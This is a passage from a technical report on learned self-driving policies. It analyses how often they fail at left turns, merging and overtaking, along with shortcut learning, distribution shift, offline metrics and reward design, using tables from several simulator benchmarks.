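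Left turns were the weakest of eight scene types in that test, with an average score of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for motorways and for following a lane in town. Turns made up 80 of the 433 scenes but accounted for half of the lost score. Over three training runs, the car had ten at-fault front collisions in left turns, nine of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. Lao Siji often arrives too early. Across all scene types, it was ahead of the human driver in 31 of the 35 front collisions with timing available, typically by 2 seconds. Its training in AlpaSim corrected its steering but never taught it to slow down, and the other cars replayed their recorded paths and could not brake for it.

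In countries that drive on the right, left turns without a separate signal phase are demanding for any driving system. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), which classifies 21 driving behaviours by what they require, ranks this type of turn highest for safety demands. The car has to judge a gap in oncoming traffic, watch for people on the crossing and stay stable through the curve, while obeying the signal and the right of way.

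*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested such turns with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system made of separate modules rather than one trained network. It staged 91 encounters and ran each three times. The car collided in 7 of the 273 runs, or 2.6%, and failed the assessment. Staged encounters are probably harder than ordinary left turns, but if each ordinary turn carried the same independent risk, about 23% of routes with ten of them would end in a crash. All seven collisions occurred in runs that began with at most 1.11 seconds to a possible collision. They came from five of the 91 encounters, two of which ended in a collision in two of their three runs.

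## Conflicts with other road users

On a turn without traffic, a policy mainly has to steer well. When another road user is in the way, it also has to decide whether to go, wait or brake. A longer route usually contains more of these decisions. The added risk depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs and how often the policy handles it badly.

### Success by situation

Bench2Drive can help with the second of these because each of its 220 short routes stages one scenario. The benchmark sorts routes into five overlapping groups by the ability they test. In *AgentMoT*, Huang, Chua and colleagues (2026) give success rates by group for their policy of the same name, which has the highest rate in every group among the policies they compare. The table compares it with two older policies. The UniAD figures come from *Driving on Memory*.

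| Situation | Routes | UniAD (2023) | SimLingo (2025) | AgentMoT, network only | AgentMoT, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 80 | 14% | 54% | 70% | 79% |
| Overtaking | 45 | 18% | 57% | 71% | 89% |
| Emergency braking | 60 | 22% | 88% | 80% | 95% |
| Giving way | 10 | 10% | 53% | 40% | 90% |
| Traffic signs | 95 | 14% | 82% | 69% | 95% |

The complete AgentMoT combines a learned network with "skills", which are programs for particular tasks such as passing an obstruction or negotiating with traffic. The network can hand control to these skills. AgentMoT succeeds on 85% of all routes with them and 74% without them. Differences of a few points between papers mean little, since SimLingo's success rate on emergency braking is 78% in *Driving on Memory* and 88% elsewhere.

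Merging is the most persistent problem. The complete AgentMoT fails 32 routes, 17 of them merging routes, which make up only 36% of the benchmark. On a newer version of Bench2Drive with different routes, merging is again AgentMoT's weakest group, at 73%.

The giving-way group has only ten routes, so each one is worth ten percentage points. Five of them involve an emergency vehicle. When AgentMoT could not request a rear camera image, it averaged 70 points on these five, the score that CARLA's older rules give a car that finishes the route but fails to yield. With the rear image, it scored 100 on all five. But a rear camera alone may not be enough, because the camera-based planner DrivoR has one and also averaged 70 points on these routes, without succeeding on any.

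### Which conflicts defeat DrivoR

*Driving on Memory* also sorts the 220 routes into non-overlapping groups and compares DrivoR with MemoryDrivoR, the version that receives only stored images from earlier drives.

| Situation | Routes | DrivoR | MemoryDrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins, hard braking and sudden obstacles | 25 | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| Junctions with signals or other traffic control | 45 | 26.7% | 4.4% |
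| Unsignalised junctions and turning conflicts | 30 | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Merging, crossing a flow of traffic and changing lanes | 35 | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Obstacle avoidance and lane borrowing | 45 | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The other ten routes are the five with emergency vehicles and five with poor road surfaces. DrivoR succeeded on all five routes with poor surfaces. Lane borrowing means using a neighbouring lane, often the oncoming one, to get past an obstacle.

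These groups are small, so the order of the lower rows could easily be due to chance. DrivoR's 17.8% is 8 of 45 routes (95% interval about 9% to 31%), and its 23.3% is 7 of 30 (12% to 41%). Only the cut-in group, with an interval of 48% to 83%, clearly differs from the others. The overall level is also weak evidence about current policies, because this DrivoR is a reimplementation for Bench2Drive and did poorly on the benchmark as a whole.

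Braking is often enough to deal with a car that cuts in. Even MemoryDrivoR completed all five routes of one cut-in scenario by slowing down before every merge. To pass a broken-down lorry, however, the policy has to find a gap in the other lane and commit to it. AgentMoT likewise had its highest success rates on emergency braking and traffic signs and its lowest on merging. Live images helped DrivoR surprisingly little with merging and similar manoeuvres, with 7 successes in 35 compared with 4 without them.

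*ExceptionDrive* (2026) edited hazards into driving scenes and tested whether seven planners changed their plans appropriately. The best planner did so in 21% of cases. DrivoR did so in 4.9% of cases overall, and in 2.6% of those that required it to pass an obstacle or use a gap. The planner whose plans changed most was not the safest, so a policy can detect a hazard and still respond badly.

### Events from recorded drives

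CARLA's staged conflicts may differ from those on real roads. NavSafe-∞, a benchmark by Bao, Ruan and colleagues from September 2026, takes its events from real driving logs and renders them photorealistically in closed loop. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), the benchmark contains 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories. ReCogDrive-IL, a version of the ReCogDrive planner trained by imitation, succeeded in 29.4% of them. Adding a component that evaluates the quality of its plans raised the success rate only to 31.1%.

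*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that each event starts with two seconds of replayed driving, after which the policy drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The benchmark averages success within each category and weights all categories equally, so a rare kind of event counts as much as a common one. A success rate of 29.4% therefore does not mean that the policy would fail about 70% of the conflicts on an ordinary trip.

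### Going when it should wait

When a policy fails an overtaking route, the failure alone doesn't show whether it should have waited or whether it chose the right moment and then steered badly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* distinguishes these two errors using what it calls failure-boundary profiles.

In one test, the researchers vary only the width of the corridor between two parked cars, in 12 steps from 3.64 m to completely closed. The test car is 1.84 m wide and needs 2.30 m including mirrors and a safety margin, so they label any narrower corridor as blocked and the rest as passable.

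Each policy drives every width three times. The researchers record whether the car attempted the passage and whether it got through without contact. Plotting the share of runs against width gives one curve for attempts, called commitment, and one for clean passes, called competence. Where outcomes are mixed, they fit each curve with

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

where x is the width, β sets how steeply the curve rises, and x* is the width at which it crosses one half. This crossing is the failure boundary. If every run fails up to one width and succeeds from the next, the boundary is the midpoint between them.

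HiP-AD, a policy with six cameras, usually tries to pass through corridors wider than 2.19 m (its commitment boundary) but usually gets through cleanly only above 2.51 m (its competence boundary). TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, has these boundaries at 2.82 m and 2.84 m, so it rarely attempts a corridor it cannot manage, but it also refuses 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempt every width, even when the corridor is closed, and BridgeDrive once pushed a parked car 55 m.

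The test of left turns across oncoming traffic at a junction with signals used the same method. It varied either the speed of the oncoming cars or the spacing between them, and measured the actual gaps. Waiting was the correct decision if even a car that was already rolling could not cross within the gap with half a second to spare.

Each policy's score, called decision accuracy, is the average of how often it passed cleanly when passing was possible and how often it stopped when passing was not possible. A car that never moved would score 0.5. The table covers six learned policies and PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert.

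| Policy | Driving score | Decision accuracy | Stops at a blocked corridor | Waits for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 79.8 | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 |
| PlanT 2.0, best of three versions | 72.6 | 0.56 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
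| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 |

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD stop for a blocked corridor almost every time but never wait for a gap in traffic. A policy that stops for stationary obstacles may therefore still be unable to judge moving ones. PDM-Lite, whose demonstrations TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from, drives into 16 of the 29 gaps it should have let pass, so even a perfect copy of it would fail many of these turns.

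Timing is only part of the problem. All seven policies entered every gap long enough to cross from a standstill, but most of the learned ones hit something in some of those gaps. When the spacing varied, HiP-AD crossed none of its six usable gaps cleanly. When the speed varied, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo collided in easy gaps as well as hard ones, and their competence boundaries are too uncertain to be of much use.

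The driving score hides some of these differences. At the blocked widths, SimLingo pushes through and averages 52 points, while the policies that stop every time average 38 to 41. BridgeDrive also has a higher average driving score than TransFuser++, even though its decision accuracy is well below that of a car that never moves.

Three runs per width is also a small sample, since CARLA is not fully deterministic. Five runs of the same variant with the same traffic seed produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The middle of the ranking changes with the safety margin used to label the gaps, but PDM-Lite and TFv6 stay at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stay at the bottom.

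### Routes that defeat several policies

If every policy fails on certain routes, the cause may be the place or the traffic there. Huang and colleagues have some evidence on this from AgentMoT, whose network can plan in three ways. One pathway plans directly from sensor features, another adds reasoning from a vision-language model, and the third also predicts how the scene will develop. They examined 430 runs on 139 training routes. At least one run failed on 61 of the routes, and all three pathways failed at least once on 32 of those.

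That is more overlap than chance would produce if all routes were equally hard. Only 81 of the routes had runs with all three pathways. If the pathways had failed independently on those 81, with the same failure rates on every route, 32 shared failures would imply about 79 routes with at least one failure. Only 61 routes had a failure, even counting the 58 that lacked runs with all three pathways.

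This evidence is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues pooled repeated runs, so a pathway had more chances to fail on a route it drove more often. If they repeated difficult routes more than easy ones, this would exaggerate the overlap. The pathways also share part of their network and trained together on the same data, so a gap in that data could make all three fail at a place that another policy would handle easily.

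*Beyond Infraction Scores* describes a vending machine that stands partly in the lane but always leaves enough room to pass. PDM-Lite, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo each hit it in all 36 runs. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of 36 runs, which shows that the place was passable despite the other four's failures. PDM-Lite's failures probably explain those of TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from it.

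### Counting encounters

An encounter is one situation in which the policy has to deal with another road user or an obstacle. If a route has λ encounters of some kind per kilometre, and the policy fails each with probability q, that kind adds λq to the hazard rate. Adding up all kinds gives

h = λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …

If encounters occur at random and their outcomes are independent, the probability of a failure within d kilometres is 1 − exp(−hd), where h is the constant hazard per kilometre.

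The next table combines the complete AgentMoT's failure rates on Bench2Drive with made-up numbers of encounters on a city street and a motorway.

| Conflict | Failures per encounter | Encounters per km, city | Encounters per km, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 21% | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Overtaking | 11% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Emergency braking | 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Failures per km** | | **0.111** | **0.013** |

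A 10 km city drive then has a 67% chance of a failure, compared with 33% for a 30 km motorway drive. The motorway drive would have to be about 85 km long to be as risky. In the city, merging accounts for 30% of encounters but 57% of expected failures. On either type of road, a longer route is riskier only because it contains more encounters.

These percentages are far too high for ordinary driving because Bench2Drive stages deliberately difficult conflicts and counts infractions that don't involve a crash. The model also treats the number of encounters as a property of the road, although it depends partly on the policy. A slow car may lead to more cut-ins, and one that stops early has fewer encounters.

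If errors compounded, q would rise along the route, which would break the assumption of independence. The rough check on TransFuser++ described earlier showed no sign of such a rise.

By the same formula, a policy that has one encounter per kilometre can fail only one encounter in 100,000 if it is to meet a target of one crash per 100,000 km. Bench2Drive has far too few routes to verify such a low failure rate. Even a policy that passed all 60 emergency-braking routes could have a true failure rate of almost 5%, at 95% confidence.

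### Sensitivity to the failure rate

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculated crash risk at much lower failure rates. Their simulated car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often the car changes state. A crash can happen only in a braking state, either because perception misses the hazard or because the car responds badly to it. Popov and colleagues use "driving policy" to mean the part of the system that responds to hazards, together with any safety monitor, whereas a learned policy as defined in this report often handles perception too.

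With perfect perception and a response failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in a braking state, the car has a slightly more than 3% chance of crashing in 9,100 hours, or just over a year of non-stop driving. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance is well below 1%. Because crashes are rare at these rates, the risk falls almost in proportion to the failure rate. These failure rates are assumptions for testing the model, not measurements of a real car.

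The 3% figure can be checked roughly by hand. If the car were always braking for a hazard, the first rate would give 1 − exp(−0.091), or 8.7%. The lower figure of 3% implies that the simulated car spends about a third of its time in braking states. At an average of 60 km/h, it would crash about once in 17 million km.

Improving one part of the system helps less when other parts can also fail. In another set of calculations, perception initially missed one hazard in 10,000, and the car could crash before it noticed a missed hazard. A tenfold improvement in the response reduced the probability of a serious crash only from 1.8% to 0.6%. In the encounter model, q is likewise a sum over causes of failure, and lowering one term leaves the others unchanged.

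Above 54 km/h, the same rate of missed hazards caused more serious crashes between intersections than at them, probably because fast-moving cars encounter more hazards between intersections. In the recordings, drivers at these speeds began braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice inside one, not counting those who were already braking when they entered. Below 54 km/h, failures at intersections added more risk. An intersection can therefore be the hardest place on a route even if most of the serious crashes happen elsewhere.

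Popov and colleagues keep all these rates constant over time, so their model shows only what exposure would produce.

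## Experiments on distribution shift and shortcuts

The assumption of a constant failure rate does not hold if errors compound. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the training data, the policy's inputs or the car's position, and then letting the policy drive. These experiments have also found shortcuts, which are rules that fit the training data for the wrong reason, such as staying still because the car is already still. A shortcut can go unnoticed until distribution shift puts the car in a situation where the rule fails.

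### Perturbed examples and the inertia problem

In 2018, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a policy called ChauffeurNet on recorded human driving and added synthetic examples of recovery, in which they moved the car off its recorded path and used a smooth return as the correct answer. Early policies in CARLA used similar examples, but Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) report in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that the leading CARLA policies no longer did. The technique is harder to implement for a policy that outputs waypoints, which are future positions at fixed time intervals. Jaeger and colleagues brought it back in TransFuser++, and PlanT 2.0 also uses it.

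The inertia problem is a failure to start again after a stop. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trace it to the training data. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so low speed is correlated with no acceleration in the data. A policy that learns this correlation may stay stopped when the light turns green. They attributed a failed drive to inertia if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

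Such failures became more common as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. In most conditions, training on only 10 hours gave the best results. All the data came from one small simulated town, so extra hours added little variety.

To remedy this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. The image features then had to reflect cues such as traffic lights and free road, which made the policy less dependent on its speed reading. The table shows the share of drives that reached their destination in time without a collision, averaged over three runs, with 25 drives per condition.

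| Traffic | Training town, without speed prediction | Training town, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Moderate | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

This comparison keeps the expert and the amount of data the same and adds only a small output to the network. It tests a shortcut rather than distribution shift in general. The remedy was incomplete, since some cars still failed to restart.

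PlanT 2.0 avoids the problem by leaving the car's current speed out of its inputs. In preliminary experiments, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that including speed did more harm than good, but leaving it out also has a drawback. When they raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the policy planned to stop closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed more distance to brake. A car that is already slow may then stop braking or even accelerate.

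The risk from inertia grows with the number of stops on a route. If a policy fails to restart after 2% of stops, 18% of routes with ten stops and 64% of routes with fifty will end in a timeout.

### The target-point shortcut

On the routes Jaeger and colleagues used, target points lay in the middle of the lane, on average about 30 m apart and never more than 50 m. The expert's car drove through every one, so heading for the nearest target point fitted the training data very well.

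Suppose the car drifts half a metre to the left on a straight road, further than it ever did in training. The camera image is now unfamiliar, but the policy still receives a target point 20 m ahead in the middle of the lane. It plans a path to that point, which takes a correction of only about 1.4° and returns the car to a familiar position. Now suppose the target point is round a right-angled corner, 20 m ahead and 20 m to the side. The straight line to it runs at 45° to the road, so a car that follows this line cuts the corner and may enter the opposing lane.

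When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the paths planned by two policies, TransFuser and LAV, bent towards the nearest target point. In their test at night in a town kept out of training, TransFuser and a third policy, TCP, planned to cut a turn. TransFuser also outputs a map of the surrounding road, which was quite accurate at the time. The network had therefore detected the turn, but its planning layers did not use that information.

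The researchers suspected that the policy depended on the target point because of average pooling, which averages the network's features over the whole scene and discards their positions. Replacing it with an attention layer, which keeps the positions, reduced this dependence. In the table of TransFuser results, the policy with a command received only instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection".

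| Navigation input | Pooling | Perturbed examples | Driving score | Route completion | Route deviations per km | Collisions with static objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Average | No | 32 | 56% | 0.86 | – |
| Command | Average | Yes | 35 | 54% | 0.99 | – |
| Target point | Average | No | 39 | 84% | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Target point | Attention | No | 43 | 93% | – | 0.55 |
| Target point | Attention | Yes | 49 | 90% | – | 0.10 |

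Each row averages the results of three trained networks, each tested three times. The test used only four routes in two towns kept out of training, and each route was driven in four kinds of weather. Driving scores varied by 3 to 9 points between training runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

The rise in route completion from 56% to 84% may reflect more than recovery from drift. A target point also shows where to turn, and a route deviation can be either a wrong turn or a drift of more than 30 m. Changing the pooling also alters the network itself.

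The last two rows come closest to a test of distribution shift caused by the policy's own steering. Both use the same network design and expert, but one adds images from a second camera that the simulator shifted and rotated at random during the same drives. With these images, collisions with static objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. In CARLA these objects stand only outside the lanes, so the car must have stayed in its lane more reliably. If such collisions were independent, the share of 1.5 km routes with at least one would fall from 56% to 14%.

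The policy that received only commands didn't complete more of its routes with the perturbed examples. Being able to return to the lane may not help much when the car takes a wrong turn.

The average results also don't show whether the risk of deviation rises along the route. If a policy deviated at a constant rate of 0.86 times per kilometre and nothing else ended its drives, it would complete 56% of a 1.5 km route on average, which matches the measured average. But a rate that rises along the route would fit about as well, because route completion varied by 12 points between training runs and some drives ended for other reasons.

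### Distance since the last target point

If each target point brings the car back to the middle of the lane, drift depends on the distance since the last target point rather than since the start of the route. On a 1.5 km route with a point every 30 m, the car would return to the middle about 50 times. Its risk may rise between points and fall at each one, but a plot of failures per kilometre would look flat.

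Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard x metres after a target point is a × x, and that the next point resets it to zero. With points s metres apart, the average hazard is

a × s / 2

so doubling the spacing doubles the risk per kilometre. Points 200 m apart would make the route 6.7 times as risky as points 30 m apart, although the road and the policy are the same. The newer CARLA routes described earlier can have hundreds of metres between points, so a policy that relies on them for recovery gets far fewer corrections there.

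Jaeger and colleagues compared target points with commands but did not vary the spacing between points. A direct test of spacing would require driving the same routes with points 30, 60 and 120 m apart and plotting each failure against the distance since the last point. It would also require recording where the points lie relative to corners, because a point just past a corner can cause a failure instead of preventing one.

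A policy can learn to depend on other navigation inputs in a similar way. Lao Siji's recovery training, for example, made it follow an inaccurate route line. Jaeger and colleagues warn that CARLA supplies precisely mapped target points, which a real car might not have. An error in the map or in the car's estimated position would make the car recover to the wrong place.

### Controlled changes to scenes

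PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move one object, or the car itself, and see how the plan changed. They found several cases where the policy had learned a pattern in the demonstrations but not the reason for it.

| Change to the scene | PlanT 2.0's plan |
|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane or the roadside | Swerves as if they blocked its own lane |
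| Cones removed, main warning sign left in the road | Drives on without avoiding it |
| Car placed very close to roadworks | Changes lane too gradually and would hit them |
| Car rotated by 10–15° while oncoming traffic blocks the way past an obstacle | Speeds up to normal driving speed |
| Car placed less than 6 m from a parked car that is pulling out | Drives on at 36 km/h |

PlanT 2.0 learned its response to rotation from the expert, PDM-Lite, which begins to pull out only when the road is clear. In the training data, a car at an angle to its lane therefore nearly always has a free path. If PlanT 2.0 starts to pull out by mistake, the car's angle becomes a cue to continue, even into oncoming traffic. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions weakened this shortcut but did not remove it.

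In the parked-car scenario, one error leads to a worse one within a single encounter. PlanT 2.0 plans two seconds ahead, and this arrangement of parked cars appears in only one CARLA scenario, so the policy learned to brake before the parked car had moved. But when the parked car pulls out depends on the speed of the approaching car. Braking early therefore delays the pull-out and leaves the policy much closer to the parked car than the expert ever was. In this unfamiliar position, the policy accelerates and hits the other car.

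Other failures happen without a distribution shift. PDM-Lite passes obstacles with very little clearance, so a small error in copying its path can make PlanT 2.0 scrape them. PlanT 2.0 also repeatedly hit roadside fences when oncoming cars strayed into its lane, because its inputs don't include fences.

These tests changed individual plans, but Gerstenecker and colleagues do not report how many points the policy loses to each shortcut. On Bench2Drive, PlanT 2.0 succeeds on 83.8% of routes and PDM-Lite on 92.3%, so imitation loses about 8 percentage points from all causes combined. Many of the remaining failures occur where the car has to pass an obstacle. Removing the road map from the policy's inputs did not lower the driving score, which was 93.3 without the map and 92.4 with it, so completing these scenarios evidently takes little knowledge of the road layout.

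On the long validation routes, a version that output only waypoints had a normalised driving score of 8.1. Adding a separate path for steering, made of points at fixed distances, raised the score to 28.6. Both versions learned from the same data and expert. A low score on long routes can therefore come from a poor representation of the plan, and is not by itself evidence of distribution shift.

### Training on the policy's own driving

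Training on the policy's own driving, as DAgger does, covers the errors the policy actually makes, whereas perturbed examples cover errors that an engineer chooses. *RoaD* (2025), by Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, fine-tunes a policy on its own closed-loop drives, treating them as demonstrations. OPTED, which also uses the policy's own driving, did better than other fine-tuning methods in AlpaSim, as described earlier.

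Improvement after such training is evidence about distribution shift only if the comparison rules out other benefits of additional training. Those other benefits can be large. Jaeger and colleagues had the expert drive the same training routes three times with different traffic, which tripled the data without adding any of the policy's own mistakes. The driving score rose from 54 to 60 and route completion from 92% to 98%, although training also took three times as long. The gain in driving score is as large as the gain from perturbed examples in the table above. Lao Siji's recovery training also seemed useful until its developers compared it with a policy that had simply trained for longer.

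A good control would use the same network, number of new examples and number of training steps, but take the examples from positions the expert reached. The same expert should produce the original data and label the positions the policy reached. Otherwise a change in driving style could explain the improvement.

*LEAD* (2025), by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, addresses a different mismatch, in which the expert program in a simulator has information that the learner's sensors cannot provide. The learner therefore cannot predict some of the expert's actions from its own inputs. Narrowing this gap can improve driving without any examples of the policy's own errors. The result tests the effect of the demonstrations and inputs, and does not show whether the policy can recover from its errors.

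Test-time adaptation changes how a policy behaves while the car is driving, without changing the policy's weights. In the version Zhao and colleagues tested in BridgeSim, the policy proposes several plans, and a separate scorer chooses among them. The scorer projects each plan forward and estimates its discounted reward only up to the plan's last step, because predictions beyond that are unreliable. A plan that would make the car hit something or leave the road scores zero. The car keeps the rest of its previous plan unless a new one scores higher, which prevents it from switching back and forth. Another network adjusts the features from the simulator's images to resemble those from the policy's training images.

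The table gives results with traffic that reacts to the car. RAP is a policy trained with additional, simplified views of each scene. The driving score here is route completion multiplied by an average of safety and comfort scores.

| Policy | Driving score, before and after | Route completion, before and after | Staying on the road, before and after | Avoiding at-fault collisions, before and after |
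|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 → 62.7 | 59.9 → 72.3 | 85.5 → 95.6 | 95.4 → 96.9 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 → 54.0 | 45.9 → 67.9 | 82.1 → 90.5 | 94.6 → 96.1 |
| RAP | 60.0 → 79.1 | 77.2 → 86.2 | 88.8 → 98.6 | 97.7 → 98.3 |

The gains of 17 to 22 points came mostly from staying on the road and getting further along the route. With hostile traffic, the gains were 14 to 20 points, and RAP's collision score rose only from 95.0 to 95.3.

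The results show that the policies often proposed a better plan than the one they chose, but the experiment is not a clean test of distribution shift. The scorer has a map and the speeds of nearby vehicles, which the original policy may not have, and it selects plans using measures that also make up much of the final score. Choosing well among plans also differs from producing a good plan in an unfamiliar position.

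Zhao and colleagues also lengthened the drives from 4 to 16 seconds and found that scores fell less with adaptation. They attribute the original decline to compounding errors. However, a constant hazard of 0.05 per second would also produce a decline, from 82% of drives without failure after 4 seconds to 45% after 16. Cutting the hazard to 0.02 would make the decline smaller, from 92% to 73%, without any change in how errors compound.

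### Unfamiliar towns, weather and images

A policy can also meet unfamiliar situations without having made a mistake, for example when it reaches a town that was not in its training data or when rain starts. Recovery training does not address this kind of shift, because an expert driver would face the same town and weather.

Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 with and without data from Town13, where the validation routes are located. Zimmerlin and colleagues had done the same with TransFuser++. The last column below gives a rough infraction rate calculated from the normalised scores, treating each infraction as a vehicle collision.

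| Policy | Town13 in training | Normalised score | Route completion | Collision equivalents per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Yes | 28.6 | 90.6% | 0.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | No | 13.4 | 83.4% | 0.9 |
| TransFuser++ | Yes | 4.9 | 68.5% | 1.2 |
| TransFuser++ | No | 2.1 | 50.2% | 1.5 |

Both scores fell by more than half, but the infraction rates rose by only about 60% for PlanT 2.0 and 20% for TransFuser++. The normalised score magnifies the difference because its penalties are harsh.

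Even these increases cannot be attributed to the unfamiliar town alone, because removing Town13 also made the data less varied. Almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's original data came from Town13, and Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with repeated examples from the other towns to keep the dataset the same size. A fairer control would keep Town13 and remove an equally large and varied part of the other data.

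These routes are entirely in Town13, so the surroundings are unfamiliar from the start. A longer route through a real city might begin in a district that the training data cover and leave it later. Suppose a policy has 0.5 infractions per kilometre in familiar districts and 0.9 elsewhere, and each 10 km route crosses the boundary at a random point. The average rate over many routes would then rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 with distance, as it might if errors compounded. Starting new drives just beyond the boundary would distinguish the two explanations, because an unfamiliar district would produce the higher rate immediately. The effect of weather that changes during a drive should be tested the same way, by starting new drives in the rain.

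Driving in an unfamiliar town does not always lower a policy's success rate much. In Codevilla and colleagues' test without traffic, the policy with speed prediction went from 97% success in the training town to 90% in a new town with new weather, while the version without it went from 92% to 66%. Much of the larger drop was therefore linked to a shortcut. Traffic had a larger effect on the policy with speed prediction, lowering its success in the training town from 97% on empty roads to 42% on crowded ones.

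*Driving on Memory* tested whether camera-based planners had memorised locations, using geographical splits, which separate the places in the training data from those in the test. The planners' behaviour did not support this explanation. They apparently got the road layout from the images in front of them, so a new place need not be a large shift for them. The result gives little evidence about how well they recover from their own mistakes.

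MemoryDrivoR, however, plans without live images and would have no stored views to retrieve on a road that nobody had recorded. Its risk would probably jump where the stored views end. A planner with neither cameras nor stored views scored 72.9 on NAVSIM, about 18 points below MemoryDrivoR.

A change in how the images look can be a distribution shift by itself. Zhao and colleagues isolated this effect from the policy's errors by keeping the car's positions the same and changing only the source of the images. The plans became much less accurate, and adjusting the image features recovered most of the lost accuracy. In closed loop, however, similarity to the training images did not determine which policy drove best. In 8-second drives in BridgeSim, a NAVSIM version of LEAD's policy scored 26.3, while the original TransFuser, also trained on NAVSIM data, scored 41.5. Openpilot, which its developers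 did not train for any of these benchmarks, scored 64.8, the highest of the unadapted policies.

### Offline error and closed-loop driving

If small errors always compounded in the same way, a policy's error on recorded driving would be a good guide to how it drives. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether it is, using 82 versions of TransFuser on the 1.5 km routes of Longest6. They calculated the correlation across the versions between error on recorded data and driving score in closed loop, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

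One offline measure sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts how often the policy picks the wrong category. Its correlation with the driving score was only 0.22, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in score between versions. Another measure, which counts errors larger than a tenth of the correct steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56 and accounts for about 31%. An earlier study recommended both measures, but it used simpler roads and did not account for collisions.

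Aich and colleagues' own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the policy is uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty uᵢ in situation i, they switch off random parts of the network, repeat the prediction several times and take the variance of the answers. The weighted error is then the average of

uᵢ^γ × errorᵢ

where γ here is an exponent that sets how much uncertainty counts. A combination of such errors had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with about 0.61 for the best existing measure. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks raised it to 0.80. The improvement suggests that errors in rare or difficult situations matter more than the same errors on an easy road.

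The study does not isolate distribution shift. The 82 versions differ in network size, sensors and length of training, and in some the researchers switched off 10 to 30% of the network at random during the test. Including these weakened versions widens the range of competence, which usually makes correlations stronger. Similarly competent policies would probably be harder to rank. On a small remote-controlled car, the new measure did best in short staged tests, but on longer outdoor routes a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the driving score better.

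Offline measures also become less useful as the drive gets longer. In BridgeSim, Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the 4-second plan. DiffusionDriveV2, a version of DiffusionDrive fine-tuned on an open-loop reward, scores higher than the original on NAVSIM, but in 8-second closed-loop drives it scored 29.8, compared with 43.3 for the original.

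## Reward design in policies trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the situations its own driving leads to. If the car drifts towards the kerb during training, the policy also learns from what happens next, which removes one of the main causes of compounding error. The remaining crash risk depends partly on the reward, because under almost any weighting of progress against crashes, a policy earns the most reward by accepting some risk.

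### From the reward to the accepted risk

The earlier example of a car waiting to turn across traffic took as given how much reward the car loses by waiting or crashing. In practice, both losses follow from a few numbers that engineers choose. Most of the numbers here come from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, in which Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and the waypoints are about 5 seconds apart at the speed limit. Each simulation step lasts 0.1 seconds. At the strictest setting, a car that hits another vehicle at 10 m/s loses 2 points and its drive ends. The example assumes a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the value that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) use in *CaRL*.

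On average, the waypoints bring in 0.25 / 50, or 0.005, per step. With discounting, an endless drive at this rate is worth

V = 0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.5

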